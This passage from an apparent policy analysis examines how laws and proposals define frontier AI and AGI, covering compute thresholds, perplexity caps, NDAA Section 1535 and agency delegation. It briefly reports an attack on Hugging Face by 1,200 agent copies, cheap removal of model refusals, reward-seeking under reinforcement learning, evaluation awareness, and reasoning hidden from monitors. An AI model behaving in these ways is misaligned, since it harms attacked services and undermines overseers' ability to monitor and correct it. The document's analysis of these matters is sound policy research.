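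The rules for altering a model have a similar gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who did it would have no duties as a provider of the altered model. Biden's modification clause dealt with such changes by classifying the original model according to what an easy change could bring out. The EU approach also leaves the main burden on the original provider.

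Both texts classify individual models, not groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Biden's order could still account for such a group, because its test was whether a model *enables* powerful cyber operations, and a model can enable an attack by running in 1,200 copies. The EU rules cover groups through the duties they place on providers. Once a model is in the category, its provider must assess risks and report serious incidents, however many copies caused them. Uuk relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

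However, one of the two models behind the attack was unreleased, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could argue that this exception covers a model still undergoing a cybersecurity test. The Commission could reply that, under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run, and providers of models with systemic risk are expected to assess the dangers from then on. The Court of Justice would have to decide which reading is right. Until it does, the EU's authority over a model is least certain before the model is released.

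## Amounts of computing and other measurable substitutes

State laws in California and New York define a frontier model mainly by the amount of computing used to train it. The EU uses such a figure only to establish a presumption. An official applying a computing threshold doesn't have to judge how well humans perform any task or which models are currently the best in the world.

### Counting a training run

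A language model contains a large number of adjustable parameters and learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a "dense" model, which uses every parameter on every token, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

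Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25, operations, slightly more than Meta used for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. The EU would presume that this model has high-impact capabilities, and the pause in S. 5493 would apply to it, because both use a threshold of 10^25. The model falls below the 10^26 threshold in California's law, New York's law, S. 2938, S. 5616 (a 2024 Senate bill), and Biden's revoked order.

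The developer might then use another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The total would rise to 1.05 × 10^26, and the state laws would cover the model too.

Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only that fraction enters the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them on each token takes about as much computing as a dense model with 50 billion, so the total parameter count is a poor guide to a model's legal position.

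An outsider who doesn't know a model's parameter count or the number of tokens it was trained on can estimate its training compute from the hardware. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and S. 5616

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one that was trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, has general output and can be used for a wide range of tasks, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but not the computing customers use to run the finished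 model.

The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million, according to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release a frontier model.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 with superintelligence as its only intended product, raised $1 billion that year before it had anything to sell. A company like that could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and still be exempt from the framework duty until it had enough revenue.

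California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes to the Legislature, but it can't change the number itself. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the bill's scope, according to a supporting statement in the Legislature's analysis. The legislators expected the definition to become outdated. In its findings, *California SB 53* (2025) warns that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

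New York adopted nearly the same definition as California after amending its first version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the first version applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, while the final one follows California on which models count. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also defines large developers by revenue instead of computing. A company that had spent $150 million on training frontier models but had $50 million in annual revenue would have been a large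 developer under the first version but not under the final one.

The pairing of 10^26 with $100 million came from SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly analysis shows that the bill priced the computing at average market rates when training began. A cost test like this weakens as chips get cheaper. In the example above, if the price of a chip-hour fell from $2 to $1.40, the same run would cost about $97 million, and the law would no longer cover an identical model.

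U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed a federal version in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review "covered frontier" models before deployment. A model would have been covered if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, was accessible to users in the United States, and was either "broadly capable" and general-purpose or built for cyber capabilities, nuclear development, radioactive materials, chemistry or biology. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes based on what models could do. The bill expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after its introduction.

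Two of its conditions fit badly with its purpose. Outside users can't normally access a model until the developer deploys it, so on a strict reading the office would have had nothing to review before deployment unless the developer's own staff counted as users. The biology condition would have covered almost nothing, because training the largest specialised biological models of the time had taken roughly a hundredth of 10^26 operations. Biden's order had avoided this problem by setting a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

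None of these texts describes a model above the threshold as AGI. California law does not treat a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations as more intelligent than one trained with 9 × 10^25. But the larger model's developer has to publish documents and report incidents, and under S. 5616 would have had to submit the model for review.

### Why drafters like the number

The developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens, so it knows the approximate figure before training begins. The formula is also precise enough to leave little basis for a vagueness challenge, although lawyers could still argue about what counts as a material modification.

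An auditor can check a reported amount of computing against evidence outside the model, such as chip purchases, electricity use and cloud invoices, but there are no comparable records of a model's ability to deceive.

Drafters also want to avoid burdening small companies. The statement in California's bill analysis said that companies at this scale were "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their most advanced models. S. 5616 declared that new requirements should not "bar new entrants".

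Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the best-known defence of computing thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that computing is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that it should serve as an initial filter. A model above the threshold gets a closer look, and tests of its capabilities then determine which precautions its developer must take. On this view, a harmless model above 10^26 operations doesn't show that the law is flawed, because the tests will identify it as harmless with modest effort.

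The defence works well against the complaint that a threshold catches safe models. It is much weaker against the complaint that a threshold misses dangerous ones, because the filter never sends models below the threshold on for testing. Its strength in 2026 depends on how many capable models fall below the threshold.

### Capable models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. These include some models that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably fewer operations, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training.

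McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Epoch AI calls this effect "software efficiency", meaning that developers can reach the same capability with less training compute. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, and California's law would not cover the new model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run passing 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also in Chinese.

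Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires developers to report serious incidents only when they involve frontier models, so an accident with a smaller Claude model could go unreported. IT之家 also reports McCandlish as saying that reliance on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The models in that incident were OpenAI's, and McCandlish concedes that Anthropic can't see other companies' training figures, so only OpenAI could confirm this.

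Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this could burden smaller companies and help the best-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, which seems inconsistent with McCandlish's account except for the very largest models. Sacks's worry is reasonable if computing is the only test, but much weaker if the law also has a revenue test, because a small company that passes 10^25 would still avoid the main duties. McCandlish adds that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient.

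These laws do not count the computing a model uses when it runs. A "reasoning" model can improve its answer by generating more intermediate steps, and customers can pay for more steps without any change to the model's parameters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. SB 53 does count the computing used for reinforcement learning.

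This omission matters even more for groups of agents. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If 1,200 copies of the 500-billion-parameter model each generated ten million tokens while attacking a website, they would use about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/3,000 of the number used in the original training. Even if a law added those operations to the total, the total would barely rise, though the group might do things that one copy can't.

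Distillation produces the largest gap. Training a model with eight billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, many of them written by a larger model, takes about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 0.5% of California's threshold. The New York bill that legislators passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million, which would have left out the cheapest copies. California's definition, which New York has since followed, has no such clause.

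These laws exclude the hurricane model twice over, since it is neither general nor anywhere near 10^26.

Meanwhile, the number of models above each threshold keeps growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. If a law instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, they expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the forecast for 10^26 may be too high, because developers have found ways to build leading models without using that much computing. A fixed threshold can therefore cover large, outdated models while missing efficient new ones, and raising or lowering it makes one of those problems worse.

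### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, also relied on amounts of computing in a draft treaty it published in 2025. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so states would enforce limits on the computing used for training instead. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 operations and allows training between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. It treats unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended.

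The model in the worked example would be 45 times over the limit. The small distilled copy would fall in the monitored range, so the treaty would cover a system that California's and New York's laws do not. A serious drawback is that the ban would also cover ordinary commercial models that nobody thinks could destroy humanity.

The draft would also have states track AI chips, including any cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen such chips, at the speed assumed earlier, would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Because better algorithms would shorten that time, the draft also restricts research into them, which is much harder to police than chips. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposals that rely on verifying computing. The disclosure concerns runs near 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit, so it doesn't show that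 10^24 is already dangerous. It does suggest that the limit would have to keep falling or the research restrictions would have to work.

### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing at random among four options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower values are better for both.

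In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the company's figures and argued that perplexity should "inform shared safety standards". Under his proposal, developers would agree not to pass a given level until people could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the use of perplexity in a broader proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

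The worst fault of a compute threshold is that it misses improvements from better algorithms. Perplexity captures them because it measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of how much computing the model used. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also values perplexity because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

That last advantage is also the main objection. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December 4 reply, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but says it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The capability scores that 机器之心 takes from the reply come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

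| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a more capable model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a cap would miss, using reasoning models that anyone can download. At constant perplexity, their capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores for such models regardless of perplexity. If the same held for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

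Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Customers buy the finished model and never see the loss, so a company could change its training method near the end of pretraining and recover any lost performance later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on normal text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words that people write. An auditor would spot that trick, but a subtler one, such as a new training objective that doesn't involve predicting the next token, might be hard to tell apart from honest research.

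Kaplan also fears that a cap would push laboratories towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high scores. Anthropic's automated audits found less misaligned behaviour in the much larger Fable 5.2 (2.67) than in its small Haiku 5.5 (3.19). This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable was also the model most aware that it might be being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that better pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down where people can monitor it.

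Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the cap as one of several rules, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think a shared set of test texts would be fairly easy to make. The companies would need one because each measures loss on its own data, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that even different ways of splitting text into tokens change the result. Fable 5.2 has a published loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has one of 0.761, though the two score within three points of each other on Anthropic's index.

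Altman and Brockman want limits on how far machines may exceed people, but perplexity has no useful human reference point. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, machines became superhuman years ago, when they could barely hold a conversation. A legislature could still make a perplexity figure a legal trigger for inspection, but someone would have to choose the figure by looking at what models with that score can do.

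## Leaving the term undefined or leaving it to an agency

A legislature can avoid choosing a threshold by using "AGI" without defining it, or by telling an agency to define it. In May 2024 four senators, led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy. They acknowledged that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI meant or how to tell when it had arrived, and asked the Senate's committees to "better define AGI in consultation with experts". Fourteen months later, a bill from one of the four, Mike Rounds, offered a definition (S. 2604). Less than five months after that, Congress enacted most of the bill's scheme without the definition.

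### How Congress dropped its definition

The enacted version is Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), keeps the members, deadlines and expiry date of S. 2604 almost unchanged. It mentions AGI four times in the committee's duties but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". An innovation ecosystem is a regional network of companies, universities and agencies, and the term matters only for deciding who else may sit on the committee. Congress took the five-part definition of artificial intelligence from the 2019 defense act. That definition covers both a hurricane model and GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't help anyone decide what "general" means.

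An earlier version of the defense bill included a definition of AGI, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The definition Kraus quotes has the same wording as the one in Rounds's bill, S. 2604. A legislative database's entry for that bill, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), lists the Senate's defense bill as its companion, which suggests that the definition was in the Senate's version rather than the House's. The compromise that the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees released on December 8, 2025, left the definition out.

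Those leaders most likely took it out themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), the two chambers never set up a conference committee, and the leaders negotiated the text between them. The House approved the 1,259-page text two days after its release, so few members can have debated a missing definition. Any official reason would be in the explanatory statement in the Congressional Record for December 10, which has the same standing as a conference committee's. Such statements usually record which chamber proposed a section and that the final text includes it with changes, but they seldom explain why a single definition was dropped. Neither Kraus nor the Congressional Research Service reports a reason for this one.

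A comparison of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) with the enacted section suggests one.

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Technology to forecast | What "would support achievement of" AGI | What "could enable" AGI |
| Rival countries | Their progress towards AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
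| Strategy for adoption | For AGI, with loans and purchase commitments among the funding options | For "advanced or general purpose" AI, with ways for people to override it |
| Threats | Hostile use of AGI | Hostile use of advanced AI, including AGI |
| Terms defined | AGI, innovation ecosystem | AI, innovation ecosystem |

In S. 2604, the meaning of AGI determined the scope of every duty, so the committee couldn't know what to do without a definition. In Section 1535, the term follows the word "including" in three of its four appearances, where it is only an example and the duty stays the same whatever AGI means. The forecasting duty still depends on the term, but a loose reading would give the committee at most some extra pages to write. Once the negotiators had reduced AGI to an example, they had little to gain from defining it, and by leaving the definition out they could avoid an argument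 over words such as "potential" and "most".

The committee's first duty, which is new, is to write a policy for AI systems that are "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. Like the Bletchley Declaration, this phrase compares systems with the best existing ones without fixing a date. If "existing" means existing in December 2025, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both qualify, since they are more advanced than anything available then. If it means existing on the day somebody reads the law, no real system can ever qualify, because it would have to be more advanced than itself. The second reading makes sense in a planning instruction, since the committee would have to prepare for systems that don't exist yet, but a ban read that way would prohibit nothing.

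The phrase also implies that AGI does not exist yet. If Jensen Huang is right that it arrived with Astra, then under the second reading, the policy the committee has to write would not cover an AGI already on sale, though the other duties still would.

The section doesn't define AGI, so people who described it supplied their own definitions. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's description, a system that can match or exceed people "across any task". Kraus described AGI as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) doesn't mention AGI at all. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describe the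 committee carefully but write "AGI" in two places where the statute has "general purpose" AI. This substitution turns a duty to plan for versatile software into a duty to plan for human-level machines. Calderonio made the same substitution with the European drafts.

### The committee and the next defense bill

The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the committee existed or had met, though the law doesn't require the department to announce either. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required only that it meet once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027.

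The department must publish the unclassified part of that report, so an official working definition of AGI is most likely to appear there. But the committee is not required to adopt one. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its members, who include the vice chiefs of the services, will pass the work down to subordinates, who may satisfy Congress's requirements while putting off the harder disagreements. Those would probably include what counts as AGI.

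Proposals for the fiscal 2027 bill would use the term more heavily. Two of them appear in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list published in March by a group that supports military veterans in Congress. One would add an assessment of progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, and the other would make the department's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. On June 15, the Armed Services Committees reported their bills, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) and H.R. 8800 in the U.S. House (2026). Basumallik and colleagues list provisions in these bills on autonomous weapons, AI agents, AI incidents and the AI capabilities of adversaries. The fiscal 2027 bill was still before Congress in early December.

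An annual assessment needs a definition more than a single report does. Suppose an analyst takes AGI to mean AI that outperforms experts at every task, and writes in 2027 that China is far from it. A new analyst who takes it to mean AI that matches ordinary adults at most tasks could write in 2028 that China has achieved it. Readers would see a sudden leap even if China's AI had not changed.

In the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, dated June 16, 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed defining AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". The domains listed after the word "including" are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications; cyber offence; model autonomy; persuasion; research and development; and self-improvement. The definition combines a comparison with humans and a list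 of dangerous abilities, and the two don't fit together well. An evaluator can find human experts in chemistry, but no human is an expert in "model autonomy". The word "including" also leaves it unclear whether a system has to match experts in every listed domain or only in some wide variety of domains.

Harrigan would also have the Pentagon's chief AI officer "develop and maintain an internal set of definitions" for tiers of AGI, to guide intelligence gathering, purchasing and strategy. The department would have one definition in the statute and several of its own. That could work if the statute set the scope of the programme and the tiers described what the department wanted to buy or watch for. The definitions would conflict if the lowest tier were less demanding than the statute, because officials would be applying the term AGI to systems that did not meet Congress's definition. The amendment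 could become law only if the Rules Committee allowed a vote on it, the House adopted it and the final compromise kept it.

### In Beijing and at the United Nations

Analysts of China's progress also have to translate the term. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* is the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but *tongyong* means "in general use" or "general-purpose", and writers also use the phrase for AI that is merely versatile. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. The official summary didn't define the phrase. English readers may conclude from the translation "AGI" that China's leaders had adopted human-level AI as a goal, or from "general-purpose AI" that they were responding to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

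Context doesn't always show whether *tongyong rengong zhineng* means general-purpose AI or AGI, and the Beijing city government's measures of May 2023 are an example. One heading refers to large models as an example of the technology, which fits general-purpose AI, since such models already existed and were well below human level at many tasks. Elsewhere the measures encourage research into brain-inspired systems and robots that learn through a body as new paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which sounds much more like AGI. Both meanings probably suited the city, because it wanted to fund existing industry and research into future systems under one name. Any single English term loses this double meaning, so it is safest to give the Chinese phrase beside the translation.

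President Trump's proposal to call AI "superintelligence" would create a similar confusion in English, because the word would then cover all AI, including email spam filters. According to Roll Call, Trump also told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as another way of saying "whoever wins AI".

Roll Call reports no order or memorandum putting the new name into effect, and a speech can't change the wording of a statute. Under an executive order of September 5, 2025, the Department of Defense uses "Department of War" as a secondary name, but the defense act that Trump signed three months later still gives its instructions to the "Secretary of Defense". An order on superintelligence could likewise change the wording of agencies' own documents while leaving the statutory definitions of AI as they are. It wouldn't widen the ban in S. 5493 either, because that bill has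 its own definition. But it would make documents that use the word without defining it harder to interpret, because readers would have to work out whether an official meant all AI or only AI beyond human ability.

### How courts and officials read an undefined term

American courts normally give an undefined word the ordinary meaning it had when Congress enacted the law. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), an importer argued that a tariff on vegetables did not apply to tomatoes because they were fruit. The Supreme Court accepted that botanists call a tomato a fruit, but held that it was a vegetable under the tariff law because people eat it with dinner and not as dessert.

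If Congress has used a technical term, courts look instead to how specialists use it. The Equal Pay Act requires equal pay for equal work done under similar "working conditions". In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the company had paid male inspectors on the night shift more than women who did the same job by day, and argued that the time of day was a working condition. The Court ruled against the company, finding that specialists in job evaluation used the term only for physical surroundings and hazards.

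Neither method would give a clear answer for AGI. In December 2025, ordinary speakers had no settled meaning for the term, and specialists were as divided as Goertzel and Agüera y Arcas are now. A judge would have to rely on context. Section 1535 places AGI among systems more advanced than any existing ones, so the term presumably means something beyond the models available that month.

A lawyer could also argue from the deleted definition that AGI in Section 1535 can't mean systems with the "potential" to match people at "most" cognitive tasks. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the Supreme Court said that Congress is presumed not to silently enact language that it earlier discarded in favour of other language. The argument is weak here because Congress didn't replace the definition with another. The negotiators may have agreed with the deleted definition but seen no need to include it.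 Many judges also give little weight to a law's drafting history.

A court will probably never have to decide what Section 1535's terms mean. The section gives duties only to the Pentagon, and a private citizen can't sue in federal court without some injury of their own. Courts have also usually declined to judge whether a report to Congress is good enough. In practice the committee's reading will be final, so the committee can study whatever seems important. It could take up a hurricane model as "advanced" AI, a small copy of a large model as "general purpose" AI, and 1,200 cooperating agents as "agentic algorithms". If a subject turns out not to be AGI, the committee will have wasted only the meeting time it spent on it.

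Leaving the term undefined would do far more harm in a criminal ban, because an engineer would have little hope of predicting how a court would interpret "develops artificial general intelligence". Courts can disagree about much plainer words. A federal law adds at least five years to the sentence of anyone who "carries a firearm" during a drug crime, but it didn't define "carries". In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the word covered a gun in a locked glove compartment. The justices consulted dictionaries, the Bible and newspapers, and ruled five to four that it did.

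An undefined ban could also fail to stop the developers it was meant for. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve a serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour if nothing else settles it. A court that declined to strike down the ban as void for vagueness might therefore choose the narrowest plausible meaning, such as a machine that surpasses every human being at everything. No existing system would meet that definition. A developer whose model was dangerous but didn't surpass humans at everything would then escape conviction, even though more cautious companies had already given up lawful work for fear of prosecution.

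### Silence no longer hands the question to an agency

For 40 years, leaving a term undefined could also indirectly give an agency the power to define it. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted any reasonable reading of a silent or ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. Congress could have put "artificial general intelligence" in a law without defining it and expected courts to accept any reasonable definition the agency adopted.

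The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's expertise persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. If Congress left AGI undefined in a regulatory law today, a company could challenge the agency's definition and ask a judge to choose a better one. The judge would have no technical staff and would have to choose between the parties' experts.

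Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, but it has to do so in the text of the law. *Loper Bright* mentions a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define that phrase by regulation. An AI law could likewise have an agency define "dangerous capability". Courts would then decide only whether the agency had stayed within the limits Congress set and had given proper reasons.

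Such powers come in three strengths.

| What the agency may do | Example | What happens if the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Set the definition | The European Commission's power to amend the thresholds in the AI Act | The agency's version applies |
| Propose one for approval | The Energy Secretary's power under S. 2938 | The old definition stays |
| Recommend a change | The yearly review under California's SB 53 | The old definition stays |

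The last two approaches differ less than they seem to. An agency that proposes a rule gives legislators a finished text to vote on, while one that only recommends a change leaves someone else to write the bill. In both cases, a busy or divided legislature keeps the old definition by default. Having the agency propose a rule for approval would be a much stronger option if the law guaranteed a prompt vote.

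Leaving a difficult question to an agency helps little if the legislature then limits the answer with a badly chosen number. Section 1533 of the same defense act requires a Pentagon team to create a framework for assessing AI models. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, Congress set no performance thresholds and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined, which gives the department wide discretion. But Congress did define the "major" systems that the team must assess as those with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems still confined to research or testing. The team would therefore have to assess a popular tool for summarising emails but not a model that helps 40 analysts plan cyberattacks. Basumallik and colleagues argue that the excluded systems may be at the department's frontier, where the stakes are highest.

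### Constitutional limits on delegation

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand that power to agencies. Since *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), a statute that delegates power has had to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws on this ground only in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a broad power to collect money for telephone and internet subsidies, and the dissenters wanted a stricter approach.

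The doctrine therefore leaves drafters plenty of room, provided they give the agency some instruction. A law that banned AGI and gave the term "the meaning determined by the Secretary" would be at real risk of being struck down, because it doesn't state the ban's purpose. The law would be much safer if Congress instead told the Secretary to list abilities that tests show substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The Secretary would still have to decide what "substantially" means, but would know which danger to look for.

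An agency's definition can determine what is a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple convicted of making a designer drug argued that Congress couldn't let the Attorney General add new drugs to the banned list. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The law let the Attorney General add a drug temporarily only if that was necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", and only after considering the drug's history of abuse and the risk to public health. The Court didn't decide whether Congress must give an agency more guidance when criminal penalties are involved, because this law gave enough under either standard.

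An agency also needs clear authorization from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance, as the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). If Congress told an agency to define "high-risk software" and the agency used that power to halt all frontier training, it would probably lose in court. Drafters who want an agency to be able to stop the development of superintelligence have to give it that power clearly in the statute.

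Legislators who delegate a decision to an agency often want a way to overrule it. For decades Congress wrote laws that let one chamber cancel an agency's decision, until the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House had voted to deport Jagdish Chadha after immigration officials allowed him to stay. The Court held that congressional action with legal effect has to pass both chambers and go to the president. This is why S. 2938 requires a joint resolution for any new definition of an advanced system.

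Congress could also let a new definition take effect unless it passes a joint resolution against it, as the Congressional Review Act of 1996 does for agency rules. A president will usually veto a resolution against a rule from their own administration, so opponents normally need two-thirds of both houses or a change of president. This procedure lets a president and one-third of either house keep a new definition, whereas an approval requirement lets a minority of senators block one by filibuster. The European Parliament and the Council can block changes more easily, since either can stop a Commission change to the AI Act's thresholds by objecting within three months, a period that may be extended.

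### Speed against accountability

The main argument for letting an agency set the definition is that legislatures are too slow. Suppose a new training method makes California's definition of a frontier model obsolete in February 2027, a month after the first review under SB 53 is due. The next review is due by January 1, 2028. If legislators acted on it at once, the governor could sign a bill by the end of September 2028. The bill would normally take effect on January 1, 2029, 23 months after the method appeared. If the time horizons that METR measures doubled every four months, roughly their recent pace, they would grow more than fiftyfold in that time.

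Agencies can also be slow. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer the important ones, which often takes a year or more. The Pentagon team writing the assessment framework has until June 2027, a year and a half after the law passed, and Basumallik and colleagues fear that new models will outpace the framework. But an agency can begin as soon as its staff see the problem, without waiting for a legislative session or a majority.

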